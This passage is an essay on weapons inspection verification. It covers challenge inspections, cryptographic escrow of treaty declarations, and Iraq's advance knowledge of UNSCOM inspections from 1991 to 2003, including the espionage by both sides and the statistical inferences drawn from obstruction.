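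States also want time to protect secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before it lets inspectors in. This is a legitimate use of notice, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a locked cabinet holds a trade secret or evidence of a violation.

Host states also fear that inspectors will choose sites for their intelligence value. The Cold War treaties limited this by capping the number of inspections, restricting teams to declared boundaries and letting only the host operate the cameras. START I also provided for "suspect-site inspections", but only at facilities on an agreed list. These inspections therefore could not find a missile in an undeclared warehouse, however effective the freeze was.

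Challenge inspections were supposed to reach such places. No state is publicly known to have requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A state that requested one would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing after five days, the accused state could claim they had cleared it. The accused state might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's facilities. The convention's executive council can block a request by a three-quarters vote and charge the accuser if the request was abusive.

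Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have used less confrontational methods than challenge inspections. Britain asked the convention's inspectorate for technical help after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, and a fact-finding mission investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but only weakly, because no member has requested one in almost three decades. Choosing sites by routine random draw avoids part of the problem because it doesn't accuse anyone.

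### Committing to a declaration without revealing it

A state may refuse to list its sites because a rival could use the list to choose what to bomb. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way around this in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The state writes a complete declaration of its sites and weapons at the start but hands over only cryptographic commitments to it. It then reveals the entries in stages as negotiations progress, and inspectors visit the places it reveals. The paper uses North Korea's possible nuclear disarmament as its example.

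The state can't rewrite the later entries after seeing how the first inspections went. The escrow can also help expose omissions. If satellites find a site that the state has not yet revealed, the other side can ask the state to open the matching entry. If the state can't, its declaration was incomplete. Each entry also needs a long random string so that a rival can't confirm guesses about the coordinates of suspected sites.

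If the state chooses the order in which it opens the entries, it can leave the false ones until last and abandon the process before reaching them. Suppose that 4 of 40 entries are false. A random draw of five entries for the first stage has a 43% chance of including at least one false entry, and a second stage of five raises the chance to 70%. But a random order might reveal the state's most sensitive site first, which the escrow was meant to avoid. The two sides could sort the entries into groups by sensitivity and draw at random within each group, although the state could then hide its violations in the last group.

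The same method could have closed the gap in New START's warhead inspections. Each month, each side could have sent the other a new root committing it to the number of warheads on every deployed missile. When inspectors named a base, the host would have opened that base's entries without being able to correct them first. The host would have had to record each legitimate change in a new commitment. The freeze would still have been needed to keep the missiles in place.

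## Iraq's advance knowledge of weapons inspections, 1991 to 2003

In the 1990s, Iraq often seemed to know in advance where UN weapons inspectors were going, although the rules entitled it to no notice. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and the new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. That May, Iraq accepted in writing that inspectors could enter any site without warning, whether or not it had declared the site.

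### How Iraq learned the targets

Many people handled an inspection plan before a team reached a site. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) describes the usual process, drawing on Tucker's experience as an UNSCOM inspector. Analysts in New York planned the mission. The team gathered in Bahrain, flew to an air base about 70 km from Baghdad, and worked from a former hotel in the city. The team leader met Iraqi officials to explain the mission's purpose, and Iraqi escorts, known as minders, went along on every visit.

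Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to UN radio. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, they also spied on inspectors in Bahrain and at UN headquarters in New York. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, led the American-run search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. His report, as quoted in The Washington Times (2004), says that one Iraqi intelligence directorate ran more than 40 businesses, including hotels, travel services and truck service centers, to collect information on foreigners.

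Iraq had informants inside UNSCOM as well. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. When he met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, he recognized Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had placed in UNSCOM. Tucker takes this story from the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

Flights gave Iraq a more routine warning. Inspectors needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that it could stand down its air defenses. UNSCOM tried to hide the target by naming a large block of airspace, but this worked poorly because Iraq knew where its own secrets were. If a block contained a hundred buildings and only one held anything illegal, Iraq had to clear only that one.

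Iraq also learned how inspectors chose their targets. Duelfer (2004), writing as Special Advisor to the US Director of Central Intelligence, gives two examples. Iraqi officials noticed that American analysts looked for weapons work in particular buildings, so they moved key equipment out of those buildings and dispersed it. Later, inspectors assumed that only Saddam would give orders about concealment and concentrated on the organizations that reported directly to him. Duelfer thinks this taught Iraq to avoid using those organizations.

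### Sites emptied and inspectors delayed

Several of the incidents below come from an UNSCOM briefing reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), and most of the others come from Tucker.

| Date | Place | What Iraq did | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Al Atheer, a nuclear weapons plant | A high-level committee told the plant how to hide its purpose | UNSCOM found a document dated 4 April 1991 among papers recovered in 1995 |
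| June 1991 | Abu Ghraib and Fallujah | Guards kept inspectors out while trucks removed uranium enrichment equipment | Inspectors photographed the equipment, and US satellites tracked the trucks |
| August 1991 | Salman Pak, a biological research site | Workers demolished buildings, burned papers and spread fresh soil two weeks before inspectors came | They left ashes and melted binders at the site |
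| July 1991 to March 1992 | An officer's villa near Baghdad | The officer hid tools and parts for making missiles | Unnamed sources told UNSCOM, which later confirmed it |
| July 1992 | Agriculture Ministry, Baghdad | Officials refused entry for 17 days | The refusal was open |
| March 1996 | Irrigation Ministry, Baghdad | Officials refused entry for 18 hours | Inspectors waited outside and later found an incinerator burning |

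The June 1991 case shows how much inspections depended on speed. At Abu Ghraib, inspectors glimpsed trucks carrying huge electromagnets for enriching uranium, but the trucks had gone by the time Iraq let the team in. UNSCOM's headquarters tracked the trucks to Fallujah with American satellite intelligence and sent the team the location over a secure link. The team arrived as the trucks were leaving and chased them until Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. An inspector writing in Dawn counts this as the fourth nuclear inspection, while according to Tucker only the second team entered Iraq that June. Both describe the blocked entry, the shots and the satellite tracking.

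None of these cases proves that a spy gave away a target. In some, Iraq cleared a site that it could expect inspectors to visit, and in others it held them at the gate. Tucker says that Iraqi spying compromised several surprise inspections, but gives no names or dates for them. In those inspections, teams found suspect sites cleared out as if someone had expected them. There is strong evidence that Iraq spied on inspectors, but much weaker evidence that spying explains why a particular building was empty.

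In 1998, Iraq learned from open negotiations which sites UNSCOM wanted to inspect. According to *Canaries in the Cooling Tower*, a first-hand account of UNSCOM's work, Iraq had regularly blocked attempts to inspect large areas around Saddam's palaces, where UNSCOM hoped to find documents about concealment. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan then negotiated special rules for visiting these areas, which the Security Council endorsed on 2 March. Iraq could therefore have cleared the sites before the inspectors arrived.

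### How UNSCOM tried to keep its targets secret

UNSCOM set up secure areas in Baghdad and New York, restricted who could read its reports, and gave inspectors radio call signs to use instead of names. Teams took roundabout routes so that their Iraqi minders would not know the target until the last moment. Tucker considers the office precautions modest and says that UN officials, used to sharing information freely, were slow to face the problem.

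When a team reached a site, it usually told the workers to stay until the search was over, while helicopters watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment. At the Irrigation Ministry, inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who went in or out. Watching the exits can reveal a truck leaving, but not someone burning papers indoors. Duelfer, then still at UNSCOM, admitted that after 18 hours any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed. Sending teams to several related sites at once would help in a different way, by preventing a raid on one site from alerting people at the others.

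UNSCOM also relied on intelligence from its member states. Some supplied satellite pictures and reports from defectors, and the United States lent a U-2 spy plane that began regular flights over Iraq in September 1991. UNSCOM kept the U-2's photographs for its own analysis. But before each flight it had to tell the American government which places it wanted photographed, so the United States, Iraq's main enemy, learned some of the targets that UNSCOM was keeping from Iraq.

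### The spying charge

In 1996, UNSCOM began eavesdropping on Iraqi security forces to hear them direct efforts to hide things from inspectors. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and that couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Because the same forces protected Saddam, those listening also learned about his security. American officials called this intelligence a by-product of the inspections.

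The United States also ran a second operation, which was harder to defend. In March 1996, UNSCOM began relaying pictures by radio to Baghdad from its cameras at Iraqi factories. Gellman (1999), citing American officials and documents, reports that the technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Washington did not tell Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. Butler said privately that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

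Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. An Iraqi paper, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, alleges that inspectors used their immunity to bring in surveillance equipment in sealed cases. The charge was partly right, although that doesn't make Iraq's own declarations more honest.

Inspections broke down in 1998, so the newspaper reports of early 1999 can't explain the breakdown. Duelfer's report traces it to that summer, when UNSCOM announced evidence that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into missile warheads, and Iraq apparently concluded that it would never satisfy the inspectors. Iraq ended full cooperation in August and suspended monitoring in October. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

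According to press accounts summarized by the Arms Control Association, intelligence gathered through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets for that bombing. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the reports of spying had reduced the inspection system's chances of surviving. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, but Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC inspectors until November 2002.

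### What Iraq was hiding

The Iraq Survey Group, which Duelfer led, concluded that Saddam had ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991, after inspections proved more thorough than he expected. Iraq admitted this destruction in March 1992 but said it had kept no records. In its key findings, the group describes Iraq's capability as "essentially destroyed in 1991".

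UNSCOM had good reasons to doubt Iraq's account. Iraq said it had taken about ten truckloads of missile equipment to a dry riverbed for destruction, but UNSCOM found that more than 100 vehicles had been there that month and that the destruction began only after they had left. Iraq had claimed that it had no hidden documents, but after Hussein Kamel defected, it handed over about 150 boxes of them from a chicken farm. UNSCOM also learned that Iraq had secretly worked on missile guidance in 1993 and 1994, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring.

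Iraq hid things after 1991, including documents, equipment and the extent of its past programs. UNSCOM inferred too much about weapons from this behavior. It thought that full access would very probably uncover banned items, and that Iraq's obstruction tended to "affirm this view", according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

Iraq had other reasons to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted to search the security organizations that protected Saddam. He also told American interrogators that he had tried to deter Iran by leaving it unclear whether Iraq possessed banned weapons.

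Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a state is hiding weapons or has none. A state with weapons would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If the analyst assumes that a state without weapons would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction raises the probability of hidden weapons from 50% to 90%. If such a state would actually obstruct them 80% of the time, the probability should rise only to 53%. (These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Iraq.)

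Foreknowledge also weakens the evidence from inspections that find nothing. Suppose a series of surprise inspections would have an 80% chance of finding hidden weapons if there were any. If the inspections find none, the probability that the state has hidden weapons falls from 50% to about 17%. But if the state learns the targets in advance three-quarters of the time, and always clears them when it does, the chance of finding weapons drops to 20%. Finding none then lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. An honest state can therefore give inspectors full access and still remain under suspicion, because they can't tell whether a site was always empty or was cleared before they arrived.

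After 1992, surprise inspections of suspected weapons sites in Iraq repeatedly found nothing. Tucker's 1996 study gives Iraq's improved counterintelligence as one reason. That counterintelligence probably did protect documents and equipment, but the Iraq Survey Group's later findings indicate that many of these searches found no weapons because Iraq had already destroyed them.

After inspectors returned to Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out 750 unannounced inspections at 550 sites from November 2002 to March 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A senior UNMOVIC figure told the Arms Control Association in an interview that the inspectors could not be sure nothing remained, partly because Iraq had learned so much about their techniques. *British dossier on Iraq*, a government paper from before the invasion, claimed that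 Iraq was constantly moving banned material between farms, homes, hospitals and mosques. Duelfer (2010) writes that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks when American forces took Baghdad in April 2003.

The nuclear inspectors were more confident. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake*, by a former IAEA analyst, argues that governments were wrong to disregard what inspectors had learned by early 2003. Advance knowledge probably did less damage to nuclear inspections because an enrichment plant is harder to remove overnight than a few drums of chemicals.

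### Secrecy and speed in place of a commitment

The hash of a committed training log would reveal a late change, but nothing in a building shows what was there the day before. Its owner can change what is inside until the inspectors walk in, so the target has to stay secret until the team is close, and the team has to get inside quickly.

UNSCOM's analysts usually picked targets in New York before the team reached Iraq, which gave spies days to learn them. A team could instead prepare for 40 suspect sites and roll dice on the road to choose one, so that there would be no chosen target to leak beforehand. If the list leaked, Iraq would have to clear all 40 sites, and each truck it sent would give satellites another chance to detect the operation. Inspectors would still need intelligence to draw up the list, because a random draw from every building in the country would be much less useful.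 If one stock were hidden among 5,000 buildings, 100 random visits would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

Selecting a site at random doesn't get inspectors inside, and in Iraq the host government controlled access. Duelfer notes that in 1991 the Security Council could agree on what to demand of Iraq but not on how to enforce it. An inspection agreement could set a time limit for entry and penalize any longer delay, whether or not anyone thought the delay proved that the state was hiding weapons.
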